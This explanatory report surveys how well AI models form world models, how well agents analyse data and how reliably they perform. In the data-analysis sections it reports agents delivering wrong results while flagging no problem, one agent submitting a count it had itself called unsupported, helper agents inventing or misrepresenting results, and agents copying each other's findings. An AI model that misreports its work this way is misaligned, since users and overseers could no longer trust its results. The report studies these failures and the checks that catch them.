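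A world model can therefore fail in several ways. It can cover only some places, record places but not the connections between them, or be nearly complete but still fail because the model loses track of its current position. An illegal turn alone isn't enough to determine which of these happened.

*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that a model trained on the shortest-path data can be somewhat more coherent if it has to predict several turns at once. The paper's detour test replaced only 1% of turns, so it doesn't show that the model could handle frequent detours.

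### Orbits and Newton's law

A street map only has to support navigation, but a law of physics should also help with new kinds of question. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that also applies to falling objects and tides:

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

Here F is the gravitational force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter.

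In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits has made the same step from Kepler's description of orbits to Newton's laws. They trained one with 109 million parameters (adjustable numbers) on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means the predictions account for all the variation.

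To find out what the model had learned, they designed an inductive-bias probe. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some patterns over others when several fit the examples. A person who knows Newton's law and sees a few forces will extend them using mass and distance, not some arbitrary formula. Unlike the Othello probes, this method doesn't look inside the model. It works as follows:

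1. The researchers decide what counts as the state of the world. For an orbit, this is the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. They invent 100 small tasks, each with 100 examples. In each task, the right answer is a different simple function of the state.
3. They train a separate copy of the model on each task.
4. Every copy gives answers for the same set of new orbits.
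5. The researchers check whether orbits with similar states get similar answers across the 100 copies, and whether orbits with different states get different ones. For comparison, they do the same with an "oracle", a simple program that receives the true state directly.

When the possible states can be listed, as in a board game, step 5 gives two scores:

respecting state = P(same answer | same state)

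distinguishing state = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

A model that always gave the same answer would score perfectly on the first and 0 on the second, so both are needed.

The orbit model did poorly. It often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in similar ones.

The team then trained the model further to predict forces. For each of five samples of solar systems, they used a program to search for the formula that best fit the model's answers. It found five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from the oracle's answers on all five samples.

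The comparison with the oracle isn't quite fair, however, because the oracle received the masses directly. A planet's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, F/m₁ = Gm₂/r², where m₂ is the sun's mass, so a light planet and a heavier one can follow the same orbit. The force therefore can't be determined from the orbit alone. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the model two known forces from every test system, which is enough to work out the missing constant. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses can be worked out from the movements. The formula was still wrong, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, though the force now fell with distance.

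The Othello results from the same study are more mixed. The trained transformer did no better than an untrained one on the two scores. But when both had to learn which player had more discs, the trained model reached 96% accuracy and the untrained one 75%, so learning the game had taught the model something useful about the board.

Part of the explanation may be that models group together boards with the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained an Othello model to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. Predicting the next legal move requires nothing more. The taxi model also gives similar patterns to junctions with the same exits. Beckmann and colleagues see an advantage in this, because a model that confuses two such junctions will still make a legal turn.

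### Kepler's rule or Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit model's failure to the form of its input. The original team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The tokens didn't encode that bin 3,500 was next to bin 3,501, so the model had to learn this from the data. Liu and colleagues found that the released model had learned the layout only roughly, and that a circular orbit became a set of fuzzy clouds in its internal coordinates. A model that can't measure distance accurately is very unlikely to find a law that depends on it.

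They then trained new transformers on simpler orbits, using ordinary numbers for the coordinates. They also added noise to the past positions in training, so that small prediction errors wouldn't build up. What these models learned depended on how many past positions they could see:

| Past positions visible | Ellipse dimensions (R²) | Gravitational force (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
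| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

The figures show how well a linear probe could read each quantity from the activations. The reason for the pattern is that, over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is roughly:

x(t + Δt) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it according to a, the acceleration due to gravity. A model given only two positions has to work out the acceleration, while one given 100 can fit an ellipse and extend it.

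The models given more positions also made more accurate long-range predictions, because fitting an ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Training for accurate prediction therefore did not favor Newton's rule. Planets in these simulations do follow ellipses, so fitting them is a legitimate way to predict positions. The method's weakness appears only on questions about something other than the next position.

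The two-position result doesn't show that a transformer can discover Newton's law unaided. The researchers limited the model to two positions because they already knew the law needs only two. Every simulated sun had the same mass, so the model never had to learn how mass affects the force. The researchers looked for the force in the model's activations, but did not test whether the model could use it for new tasks.

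### From small models to general ones

The taxi and orbit models had between 89 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and each was trained on one kind of sequence. They saw no text and had no way to reason in words or write a program, so their failures may not carry over to large general models.

These findings may carry over to general models, which are also transformers that first learn by predicting the next token, so any grouping of situations that predicts well enough can survive training. The 2024 study found some direct evidence of this by giving chatbots of the time puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other, for a same-place score of only 0.21.

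However, varied training data made the biggest difference in both the taxi and Othello experiments, and general models have far more varied data than the models in those experiments. There is also evidence of internal structure in language models. Liu and colleagues cite work showing that a map of the world can emerge from a model's representations of words, and Beckmann and colleagues cite studies that found mechanisms for tracking a changing situation, including in chess. But Vafa and colleagues cite analyses of Othello and arithmetic in which models relied on "bags of heuristics", meaning many narrow rules that together give mostly right answers. A 2026 study cited by Beckmann and colleagues found that language models can form a useful representation from their prompt and still fail to use it.

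General models can also state Newton's law, though the potemkin results show that stating a rule doesn't guarantee applying it. Vafa and colleagues tested this on a small scale with three 2025 models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, with the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. The masses don't change within a system, so the force is k/r² for some constant k, and one known value is enough to find k. Most predictions were poor. However, the prompt called the forces only "outcomes", so the models had to recognise which law applied before they could use it. Repeating the test with the forces labelled would show which of these steps was the problem.

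## Errors in data analysis that look like correct results

A wrong total is harder to spot than a sixth finger in a picture because it looks like any other number. People noticed every one of the obvious defects in SalArt-VQA's generated pictures. If errors in data analysis are generally harder to spot than these defects, more of them should reach the people who rely on the results. This is only an inference, but some evidence is now available to test it.

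An agent that analyses data usually writes and runs its own code, and the user may see only the final figure or chart. The code produces an error message if it crashes, but not if it answers the wrong question.

### Two wrong numbers from working code

Suppose a shop has three orders worth 100, 200 and 300, so its sales are 600. A separate table lists payments, and the third customer paid in two instalments of 150. To analyse sales by payment method, an agent joins the tables, which means that the program pairs each order with every payment that has the same order number:

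| Order | Order value | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 300 | 150 |
| 3 | 300 | 150 |

The third order now appears twice, so the order values add up to 900. If order i has value vᵢ and nᵢ payments, the joined total is:

joined total = v₁n₁ + v₂n₂ + v₃n₃ = 100 × 1 + 200 × 1 + 300 × 2 = 900

This method gives the right total if every order has exactly one payment. An ordinary join also drops orders with no payments, which can cancel out the overcounting of orders with several. If the shop had a fourth, unpaid order worth 300, its true sales would be 900, and the faulty calculation would also give 900.

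In the second example, three people report incomes of 40, 50 and 60 (in thousands), and a fourth doesn't answer. The database stores the missing answer as 0, so the column averages 150/4, or 37.5, while the incomes of the people who answered average 150/3, or 50. In general, if a share p of the values is missing and stored as 0, the column's average is the average of the real values multiplied by (1 − p).

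Fixing the average requires knowing what the 0 means. If the fourth person really had no income, 37.5 is correct, but the column alone doesn't show whether they did.

In both examples the code runs, the result is a plausible size, and a chart of it would look normal. A test that uses a tidy practice dataset would not reveal either mistake, however many questions it contains. When every order has one payment and every person has answered, the flawed program gives the same results as a correct one.

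### Tables with planted defects

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RADAR*, built a benchmark around this problem. Twelve data science experts supplied public tables, cleaned them where necessary and wrote questions about them, for a total of 53 tasks. Programs then made damaged copies of the tables, with one kind of defect in each:

- **Missing values**, such as an empty cell.
- **Bad values**, such as 9999 or "TEST".
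- **Outliers**, such as a resting heart rate of 220.
- **Inconsistent formats**, such as "22 lbs" in one row and "weight = 22" in another.
- **Contradictions**, such as a taxi ride that ends before it starts.

The defects affected at most 10% of the rows, but the programs placed them where a direct calculation would fail or give a wrong answer. The models could write and run code, and the prompt told them to watch for all five kinds of defect. Here is the percentage of right answers for four of the nine models, all from 2025 or earlier:

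| Model | Clean | Missing | Bad values | Outliers | Formats | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 100 | 50.9 | 54.7 | 83.3 | 79.2 | 41.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.9 | 73.6 | 54.7 | 64.6 | 73.6 | 44.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9 | 39.6 | 47.2 | 64.6 | 64.2 | 48.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.1 | 37.7 | 41.5 | 60.4 | 73.6 | 30.4 |

Each figure is based on about 50 questions, so its standard error can be as high as seven points, but o4-mini's drop from 100% to 41.1% is far too large to be due to chance. A buyer who tested o4-mini only on the clean tables would have concluded that it made no mistakes.

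Code helped mainly with the arithmetic. It raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the clean questions from 17.0% to 98.1%, but the model still failed on more than two-thirds of the tables with contradictions. Gu and colleagues noticed that models with code tended to apply generic routines, such as deleting every row with a missing value, without finding out what was wrong.

The scoring makes the models look somewhat worse than they are, because the benchmark accepts only one way of repairing each table. o4-mini got 67.6% right when the accepted repair was to drop the bad rows, but 44.8% when it had to replace a value, for instance by calculating a missing body mass index from height and weight. An analyst might reasonably drop that row and mention it in the report, but the benchmark would mark the answer wrong. The main comparison also doesn't include people, who would surely miss some of these defects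 too.

*AgentCheck* (2026), a smaller test from July, supports the same conclusion. It gave five agents the same prepared tool responses, some of them faulty. All five did worst when a response carried no error code but was out of date, contradictory, irrelevant or empty. DeepSeek, the strongest agent, handled 29 of 40 such cases correctly and 76 of the other 80. In one case, the agents had to find India's current population and received a figure from the 2011 census. Three reported it as current, while two noticed the year and returned the latest figure.

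### How often a failed analysis looks finished

*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, September 2026) tested the inference more directly. The study ran DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly checks its own plans and code, with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 1,054 tasks from three data-analysis benchmarks. The agent scored zero on 580 tasks. In 405 of these (69.8%), it delivered a normal-looking but wrong result and reported no problem. It failed to deliver anything on only 84 tasks.

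One task was to show two top-five rankings side by side. The agent joined them without specifying which rows belonged together, so the program paired every row in one ranking with every row in the other and produced a well-formed table with 25 rows.

These figures support the inference for this agent, since silent errors were almost five times as common as missing results. But Yan and colleagues didn't test how many users would notice the errors. Someone who had asked for two top-five lists would probably question a table with 25 rows, but would have no similar reason to question a wrong total.

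An agent can also report an empty result as a finding. *DataSage* (2025) describes an agent that had to assess the effect of a summer marketing campaign on sales. One table stored its dates as text and the other stored them in a date format, so no days matched when the agent joined the tables. The agent concluded that the campaign had no impact.

One of the three benchmarks was DABstep, which the payments company Adyen and the AI company Hugging Face built from 138,236 transactions and a set of fee rules. According to *DABstep* (2025), the best agent on its hard questions in early 2025 was o4-mini, which got 14.55% of them right and 76.39% of the easy ones. *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (2026) explains that the hard questions are difficult because the definitions are in a 22,127-character manual, not because they need complicated code. An agent that skips the manual and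 relies on the column names can write an ordinary query and get a number that looks fine but is wrong. By September 2026, established teams mostly scored between 20% and 26% on the hard questions, including Adyen, whose entry using GPT-5.4 scored 22.2%. In the 2026 paper's task set, 294 of 332 hard questions were about fees, so the scores are weak evidence of how well agents do other kinds of analysis.

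### The strongest models on a simulated company

*Argo-Bench* is the most recent test, by Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues (2026) at TextQL, a company that sells AI tools for data. It simulates a New York food delivery business with 81 million orders in a year and records spread across 235 tables. Because the researchers built the simulation, they know facts that the records don't state, such as which couriers stole orders.

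In September 2026, 14 models attempted 210 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, scoring at least 95 out of 100 on 34.8% of the tasks and averaging 59.5. GPT-6 Astra reached 95 on 27.6% and averaged 51.8. Many of the other answers were partly right, so 34.8% understates the share of useful answers.

Unlike the RADAR tables, these had no conflicting or outdated records. The models failed mostly because they read the wrong record or measured the wrong thing. One task about a discount campaign asked for separate figures for members and non-members. A member whose card is declined loses the benefits after seven days, but the contract stays on file for weeks. Twenty-four of the failing runs used the contract dates to decide who was a member. Seven of those got every other figure right to within a few dollars, so their tables would have looked credible.

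Another task was to count the location reports that couriers' phones had sent each month. Idle couriers' phones sent a report every half hour, but the database kept only the hourly ones. Of 47 completed runs, 46 got all 12 months wrong. GPT-6 Astra noticed the gap and wrote that its count did not establish how many reports the app had sent, but submitted the count anyway.

Across all the dashboard tasks, 66.9% of the data sources that had the required structure scored zero on their values. A chart built from such a source would have the right columns and labels but the wrong numbers.

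The models' stated uncertainty was also unreliable. The ranges they gave were supposed to contain the true value 80% of the time, but did so only 44.8% of the time.

Missing context explains some of the failures. One family of tasks asked where to cut $9.6 million from courier bonuses. The company paid these bonuses to avoid a more expensive kind of extra pay, but the basic prompt didn't mention this. GPT-6 Astra did a careful statistical analysis of how bonuses affected courier hours, and its plan would have lost $86,281. A new employee might well have made the same mistake. Given the same prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 worked out the purpose of the bonuses and saved $3.09 million of a possible $3.12 million. When the prompt stated the purpose and mentioned that the company had randomly withheld some bonuses, the average score across models and settings rose from 18.5 to 61.7.

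Each model attempted each task only once per setting, and all the tasks concern one simulated company. Tomitsuka and colleagues therefore present the scores as a way to compare agents, not as an estimate of how the agents would do at a real business.

Specialised systems can do much better than general agents on a particular benchmark. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) introduced questions that require combining several databases, and none of the agents it tested solved any of the patent questions. On the same benchmark, *Learned Enterprise Data Comprehension* (2026) reports 94.67% for a system that first learns how records in different databases correspond, and 55.51% for a reference agent based on Claude Opus 4.6. This is the developers' own result, but it suggests that preparing the data better can prevent many of the errors.

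Joins and complete counts remain hard for general agents. On the 33 questions in *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 had the best overall accuracy, 76.8%. But nine models averaged only 3.7% on questions that required several linked steps and 6.2% on questions about the largest or smallest item. With so few questions, these averages depend heavily on which ones the benchmark includes.

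### Mistakes in the answer keys

People make silent errors too, including the people who write benchmarks. In a text-to-SQL benchmark, a model turns a question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and the benchmark compares the query's result with that of a query written by a person. Scores on these benchmarks have risen sharply. Tomitsuka and colleagues report that the best score on Spider 2.0-Snow was 96.7% as of 24 September 2026, up from 23.8% at its release. On another benchmark, BIRD, the best system scored 82.4% and people scored 93.0%.

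These scores are reliable only if the answer keys are correct. *N-Best Hypotheses Reranking for Text-To-SQL Systems* (2022) gives an example from the original Spider benchmark. One question is about airlines with "at least 10 flights", but the reference query selects only those with more than 10. The official answer therefore omits any airline with exactly 10 flights, and a model that correctly includes one is marked wrong.

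That paper found such errors in 0.7% of the examples it tested on. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found far more in the newer benchmarks. An AI agent ran test queries to check each question and its reference answer, then SQL experts reviewed what it flagged and looked for similar errors elsewhere. They judged as faulty 52.8% of the 498 examples in a subset of BIRD and 62.8% of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples with public answers.

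One Spider query was supposed to find the weather near a given point, but it swapped latitude and longitude. A BIRD question asked about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but the reference query also counted kindergarten. Both queries run without raising an error. BIRD's annotation process included two independent annotators and an expert reviewer, which shows how easily people miss such errors even when looking for them.

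The percentages include ambiguous questions as well as wrong queries, so they overstate the share of answers that are plainly wrong. Jin and Zhu checked a version of Spider's answers from before its team updated them in October 2025, so the 62.8% can't be applied to the current leaderboard.

The errors affected the rankings. Jin and Zhu corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD examples and tested 16 systems on the original and corrected versions. Some systems moved by as many as nine places. CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, and from seventh place to first. Rankings on the uncorrected sample correlated strongly with those on the full benchmark (0.85, where 1 is a perfect match), but rankings on the corrected sample did so only weakly (0.32). This is another exception to Hardt's observation that rankings hold up even when absolute scores don't.

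The problem extends beyond SQL. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) used 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of scientific data analysis, that the benchmark's makers had confirmed. Some made a task impossible to solve, and others caused the scoring program to reject correct answers.

### Different conclusions from the same data

Unlike the examples so far, much real analysis has no single right answer, because competent people can disagree about which records to exclude or which other factors to adjust for. In a 2018 study, 29 teams used the same football data to test whether referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. In a 2022 study, 73 teams tested the same hypothesis about social policy and disagreed even on the direction of the effect.

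Such studies take years of human work, but AI agents can repeat them with much less. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports 4,946 analyses run with four models from 2025. The datasets were the football data, a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and American election surveys. Agents given the same dataset all had to estimate the same quantity. An AI auditor based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models, read the full record of each run and rejected about a third of the runs for faults such as invented results or unsuitable methods.

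The remaining analyses still disagreed widely, and on the election data some found a positive effect and others a negative one. The conclusions also depended on the instructions. Some agents were told that the hypothesis was implausible, while others were encouraged to search through many analyses for one that supported it. The share that declared the hypothesis supported differed between these two groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible, without that encouragement, made much less difference. The AI auditor rejected 57% of the runs with the strongest encouragement and 23% of those with neutral instructions, but excluding the rejected runs reduced the effect of the instructions without removing it.

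*When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, November 2026) reported a similar experiment with newer models. Gao and Xiao gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading data on a large American investment fund and six hypotheses that 164 human teams had tested on other data. The human study took 343 researchers the equivalent of 27 years of work, while the AI version took about 25 hours and cost $1,558.

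The agents' estimates of how fast trading volume had changed varied widely, with the middle half spanning 10.69 percentage points a year. Whether they counted dollars or shares traded explained 95% of the variation, and among agents that made the same choice, the range shrank to 0.25 points or less. If a fund's price doubles while the number of shares traded stays the same, the dollar volume doubles. Both measures are correct, but a reader who sees only "trading volume rose by 6% a year" can't tell which one the agent used.

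The agents considered fewer kinds of analysis than the human teams, so their agreement on a result may partly reflect shared habits. They can also agree because they copy. When Gao and Xiao showed the agents the five highest-rated reports, the spread of their estimates shrank sharply, largely because they imitated those reports.

Human researchers' analyses are imperfect too. Gao and Xiao used AI agents to re-analyse ten published management studies in 1,755 ways. In five of the papers, the researchers had explicitly described a result as robust, but by this test their own data didn't support that. AI agents also decided which alternative analyses were valid, so subject experts might dispute some of these verdicts.

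### Working code and rejected research

A research paper requires many more such decisions than a single estimate does. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents on the main questions of two machine learning papers that were still unpublished, so the agents couldn't have seen the answers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing time for experiments and web access. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for NeurIPS, a leading conference.

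The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The research team had to fix one bug in the agent software but didn't help with the research. The original authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The reviewers' main objection was that the conclusions didn't follow from the experiments. Both agents relied on small datasets that were hand-picked or artificial. One agent had to design a way to detect when a model's data has changed. It tried several signals, found that none worked well, and argued that no effective signal existed. Its reviewer called this "a huge leap". Every experiment behind the claim had run correctly, so a reader couldn't have found the error by checking the code.

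However, Kirgis and colleagues found no hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. They also had access to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents' own reviewing system never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. But the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they needed to redesign the experiments. So detecting the problem was not the main obstacle, though we can't tell from two bad papers whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

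Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced many of the same faults, although this agent did find a realistic dataset.

Two papers is a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. They had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions, which may have made them stricter. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and they disclose this as a possible bias. The result describes agents from mid-2026, and companies have since released stronger models.

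### Checks that catch these errors

The simplest check is to compare a result with a known total. In the shop example, the orders add up to 600 before the join and 900 after it, and the number of rows rises from three to four. For the incomes, it helps to report how many people answered and how many values are 0.

There is some evidence that such comparisons work. In the Argo-Bench membership task, only three runs published the right table, and all three had checked their definition of a member against a second source. GPT-6.1 Sol began with the contract dates, as the failing runs did, but started again after finding 1,057 orders by supposed members who had received no member benefit.

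Software can also run some checks automatically. Yan and colleagues built a system, also called RADAR but unrelated to the benchmark, that examines each step before or after it runs. The system rejects a join that doesn't specify how to match the rows, which would have prevented the 25-row table. If an agent searches for "United States" in a column containing only "USA" and "Canada", it rejects the search and lists the actual values.

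With the same model and tasks, silent errors fell from 405 with DS-STAR to 289 with this system, a drop of 28.6%. Errors in transforming data, such as bad joins, fell from 12.4% of delivered results to 3.7%, but errors in choosing which data to use fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. The system also changed how the agent searched its files, so the improvement can't be credited to the checks alone. The rule about joins wouldn't catch the shop's mistake, because that join does specify a match, by order number, so someone would still have to compare the totals.

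Independent re-analysis catches a wider range of errors. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the main agent was told to double-check its helper agents' work, and it caught all five cases the researchers found of a helper inventing or misrepresenting results. A spot check also uncovered a statistical error that had briefly seemed to reverse one paper's main finding. Gao and Xiao report that separate agents that cross-examined each other's work found the substantive errors before the human reviewers did. Jin and Zhu's checking agent found 85.7% of the 161 faulty BIRD examples that an earlier team of experts had identified. Human experts confirmed 83% of the problems it flagged in BIRD, so a person still had to review its reports.

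Re-analysis is much less effective when the analysts tend to make the same mistake. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) recommends running an analysis many times and with models from at least two companies, which should expose occasional errors. But in the location-report task, 46 of 47 runs across different models and settings were wrong, so a majority vote would have produced a wrong answer. The second analyst also has to work separately. In Gao and Xiao's trial runs, agents that could access each other's files copied the results.

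Written review of a finished report seems to be weaker. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, AI peer review left the spread of estimates almost unchanged. Reviewers who work from a fixed checklist will also miss decisions that aren't on it. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) points out that about a third of the 1,120 analytical decisions recovered in Bertran and colleagues' study fell outside the prepared categories, and at least one of these changed a conclusion.

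The RADAR benchmark shows that planted errors are useful for testing analysts, but there is less evidence about using them to check a particular piece of work. The method is easy to apply to both opening examples. If someone splits the second order's payment into two instalments and reruns the analysis, sales should stay at 600, but the faulty program's total rises from 900 to 1,100. If they add another person who didn't answer, the average income should stay at 50, but the faulty program's average falls from 37.5 to 30.

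## From test scores to dependable use

Someone who gives an AI agent a task needs it done correctly, on this attempt, from instructions in their own words. Benchmarks usually report only the agent's average accuracy in a single run. Two agents with the same average can differ greatly in how dependable they are.

### Two agents that both score 80%

Suppose agent A always solves the same 80 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 20. Agent B has an 80% chance of solving any task each time it tries. The difference appears when each agent attempts every task five times:

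| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Solved at least once in five runs | 80% | 99.97% |
| Solved in all five runs | 80% | 33% |
| Consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

B fails a task five times in a row with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.03%, and solves it five times in a row with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%. Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k runs pass@k, and the chance of success in every run pass^k (read as "pass hat k"). If p is the agent's success rate on a task and its runs are independent, then for that task:

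pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

consistency = (2p − 1)²

The benchmark result is the average of these values over all tasks. The last formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail outcome, p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². An agent that always fails a task therefore scores 1 on it, the same as an agent that always solves it.

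Which agent is more useful depends on whether someone can check the work. If checking is easy, B is better, because its user can rerun it until an answer passes. If no one can check, A is better once its users have learned which tasks not to give it. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k for this reason. Pass@k suits code because programmers can test several attempts and keep one that works, but an agent that handles refunds has to get each customer's request right the first time.

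Both measures need careful estimation when there are few runs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) warns that putting the observed success rate into the first formula consistently underestimates pass@k. Suppose an agent succeeds in four of five runs. The first formula gives a pass@2 of 96%, but any two of those runs include at least one success, so the unbiased estimate is 100%. For pass^2, its formula gives 64%, but only six of the ten pairs consist of two successes, so the unbiased estimate is 60%.

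Real agents fall somewhere between A and B. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o solved 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single attempt but only 25% on all eight attempts. An agent like B with a 61% success rate would have solved only about 2% on all eight. So this 2024 model could do some of the tasks dependably, though far fewer than 61% of them.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's time horizons also depend on the success rate required. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts an 80% chance.

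METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that the 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours would therefore have an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes. The curve has this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A fivefold gap between the two horizons implies a β of about 0.86. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the 99% horizon would be about 200 times shorter than the 50% one, or around 35 seconds for the model with a two-hour 50% horizon.

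That last figure is an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because estimating them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and the results would depend heavily on modelling choices and on any broken tasks. If one task in a hundred has a faulty test, even a perfect agent can't score above 99%.

The gap between the horizons also reflects differences between tasks, not just inconsistency. METR looked at tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes GPT-5's 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always solved about a third of these tasks, always failed about a third, and gave mixed results on the rest. A user could expect success every time on about a third of them and at least one success, given enough tries, on about two-thirds. Much of the uncertainty at this length is about which tasks the model can do, as with agent A,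 and a new user usually doesn't know that in advance.

The horizons are rough estimates. METR (2026) reports that its roughly 230 tasks range from one second to more than 20 hours, and that the resulting uncertainty is often a factor of two in either direction. It considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Still, the length of task that models can complete with 80% success has grown quickly, on a trend very similar to that of the 50% horizon. This is evidence against the idea that only their best-case performance is improving.

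### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, reached a less favourable conclusion. The team, based at Princeton, borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and car engineering, where an average success rate has never been enough to certify a machine. They split reliability into four dimensions and measured them in twelve ways:

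- **Consistency.** Repeated runs of a task should have the same outcome, follow similar steps and cost similar amounts.
- **Robustness.** Accuracy should survive faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- **Predictability.** The agent's stated confidence should match its actual success.
- **Safety.** The agent should rarely break rules, such as charging customers the correct amount, and any violations should do little harm.

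They tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted the 165 questions in the GAIA benchmark, which require steps such as browsing the web and reading files. They also attempted 26 airline tasks from the τ-bench benchmark, in which the agent changes bookings and issues refunds for a simulated customer.

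Each agent attempted every task five times. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and the team set it to zero where the model allowed it. The remaining variation came from sources such as tiny rounding differences on busy servers. Ordinary users often run models at higher temperatures, so their results may vary more.

Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases, while the overall reliability score, an average of the first three dimensions, rose only slightly. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Here are four of the 15 agents from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's results page:

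| Agent | Accuracy | Consistency of outcome | Predictability | Robustness | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Most reliable overall | 74.6% | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Least consistent in outcome | 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Least accurate | 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.69 |

The overall score also reflects how similar an agent's steps and costs were from run to run. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order.

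The least accurate agent had more consistent outcomes than the one that got half its tasks right, because it mostly failed the same tasks every time. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task.

### Reworded instructions and stated confidence

To test robustness to wording, the team had GPT-4o write five versions of each task in the style of a hurried user. A question about the population of the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower became a lower-case fragment ending in "latest census pls". The tracker's scores for this test range from 0.76 to 0.96 and compare accuracy on the rewritten tasks with accuracy on the originals. A score of 0.76 means that an agent lost about a quarter of its accuracy because of the change in style.

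Most leading models handled rewording well on τ-bench, but several handled it much worse on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an airline agent on τ-bench has only a few valid actions to choose from, whereas an agent that reads a GAIA question slightly differently may start a different web search. The newest models were generally a little more robust than older ones.

The rewritten tasks weren't always equivalent to the originals. One version of the Eiffel Tower question named France and Paris, which gave away the first two steps of the answer. Hints like this could hide some of the sensitivity to wording, while rewrites that lost information would exaggerate it.

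The agents seemed to cope very well with a fairly mild test of technical faults. The test disrupted 20% of tool calls, then made up to three attempts to recover each one, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. According to the paper's pseudocode, the agent receives an error only if all three attempts fail, which happens on 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 2%, of calls. High scores on this test are therefore weak evidence that agents can handle an unreliable system.

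Calibration, which is part of predictability, did improve. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. The team asked each agent to rate its confidence after every task, and the ratings from recent models, especially Claude, matched their actual success rates much better than those from early models did.

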